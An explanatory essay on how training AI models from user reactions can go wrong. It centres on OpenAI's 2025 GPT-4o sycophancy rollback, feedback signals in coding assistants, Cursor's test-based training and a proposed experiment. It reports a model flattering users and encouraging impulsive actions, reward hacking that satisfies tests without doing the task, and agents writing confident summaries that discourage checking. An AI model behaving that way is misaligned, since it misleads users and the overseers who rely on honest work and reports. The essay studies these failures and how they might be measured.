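In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

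Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company did not estimate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

OpenAI's standard tests before launch generally looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

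The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it partly measured the same reactions that training had rewarded. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to:

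- let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- introduce an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

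### Flattery is not a decline in judgement

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users had become worse judges. Like the models that Wen and colleagues trained, GPT-4o probably adapted to a weakness that people already had. The episode shows that training on user reactions can make a model worse, but it is not evidence of complacency or deskilling.

A company could test whether the model has become more persuasive or people's judgement has changed by holding either the raters or the answers fixed. If the same people give higher ratings to a new model's answers, and independent checks find those answers no better, the model has become more persuasive. If people rate an unchanged set of flawed answers more highly after six months with the product, their judgement has changed. Measuring long-term satisfaction may help reveal flattery, since someone can come to regret advice that felt good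 at the time. It helps less when people fail to check the work, because a programmer who never notices a hidden fault may stay satisfied for years.

The problems could also reinforce each other. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tired users approve plans that sound fluent, and that a developer who counts those approvals as successes will train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries would make users even less likely to check carefully. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't report measuring it.

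### Signals that depend less on attention

AI developers can also wait to see what happens to the work. Sahoo and colleagues found that users of a coding assistant later deleted 18% of the suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%, according to Sergeyuk and colleagues. An AI developer who recorded only the acceptances would have counted all of the accepted code as good.

| Signal | What it requires from people | How it can still mislead |
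|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | The user reads it straight away | People accept out of habit |
| Edit that stays in the code | Someone looks at the code again | Nobody rereads it |
| Later reversal or bug report | Someone notices a failure | Silent faults never appear |
| Automatic test result | Someone has written a good test | The model satisfies the test without doing the task properly |

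Reversals and bug reports are useful because a crash can draw attention to code that nobody read, but they arrive slowly. With a new version every five hours, a bug that surfaces a week later comes from a model more than 30 versions old. Jackson and his co-authors explain that data from older versions make training harder. Cursor's rapid cycle therefore favours quick reactions, which depend most on the user's attention at that moment.

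Test results can be quick and independent of the user. For Composer 2.5, Cursor took working code with many tests, removed a feature and had the model rebuild it, using the tests to supply the reward. This training also led to unexpected reward hacking. Tests can't check everything a user wants, such as whether colleagues can understand the code. Programmers still have to judge that, and Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that those who learn with a chatbot may be less prepared to do so.

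### No public measurement of the whole loop

No public study appears to have measured the whole loop in a product. Cursor retrains on users' reactions but has not reported how carefully those users checked its output. Anthropic's test measured checking, but not what a model would learn from the testers' approvals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, until AI tools wrote most of their code, but it studied where the extra work went, especially in code review, rather than this loop.

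A company with its own product could run the missing experiment. It could randomly give half its users the ordinary interface and the other half one that encourages checking, then train a separate model on each group's reactions for several rounds. To test whether the second interface worked, the company could plant known errors and see whether people catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use it to assess staff. The planted errors would also have to be harmless, like the commands in Anthropic's test, which changed only the text on the screen.

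The company would then compare the two models on tasks with independently verified answers. If careless acceptance damages training, the model trained on feedback from the ordinary interface should make more of the mistakes that its users missed, and the gap should grow with each round.
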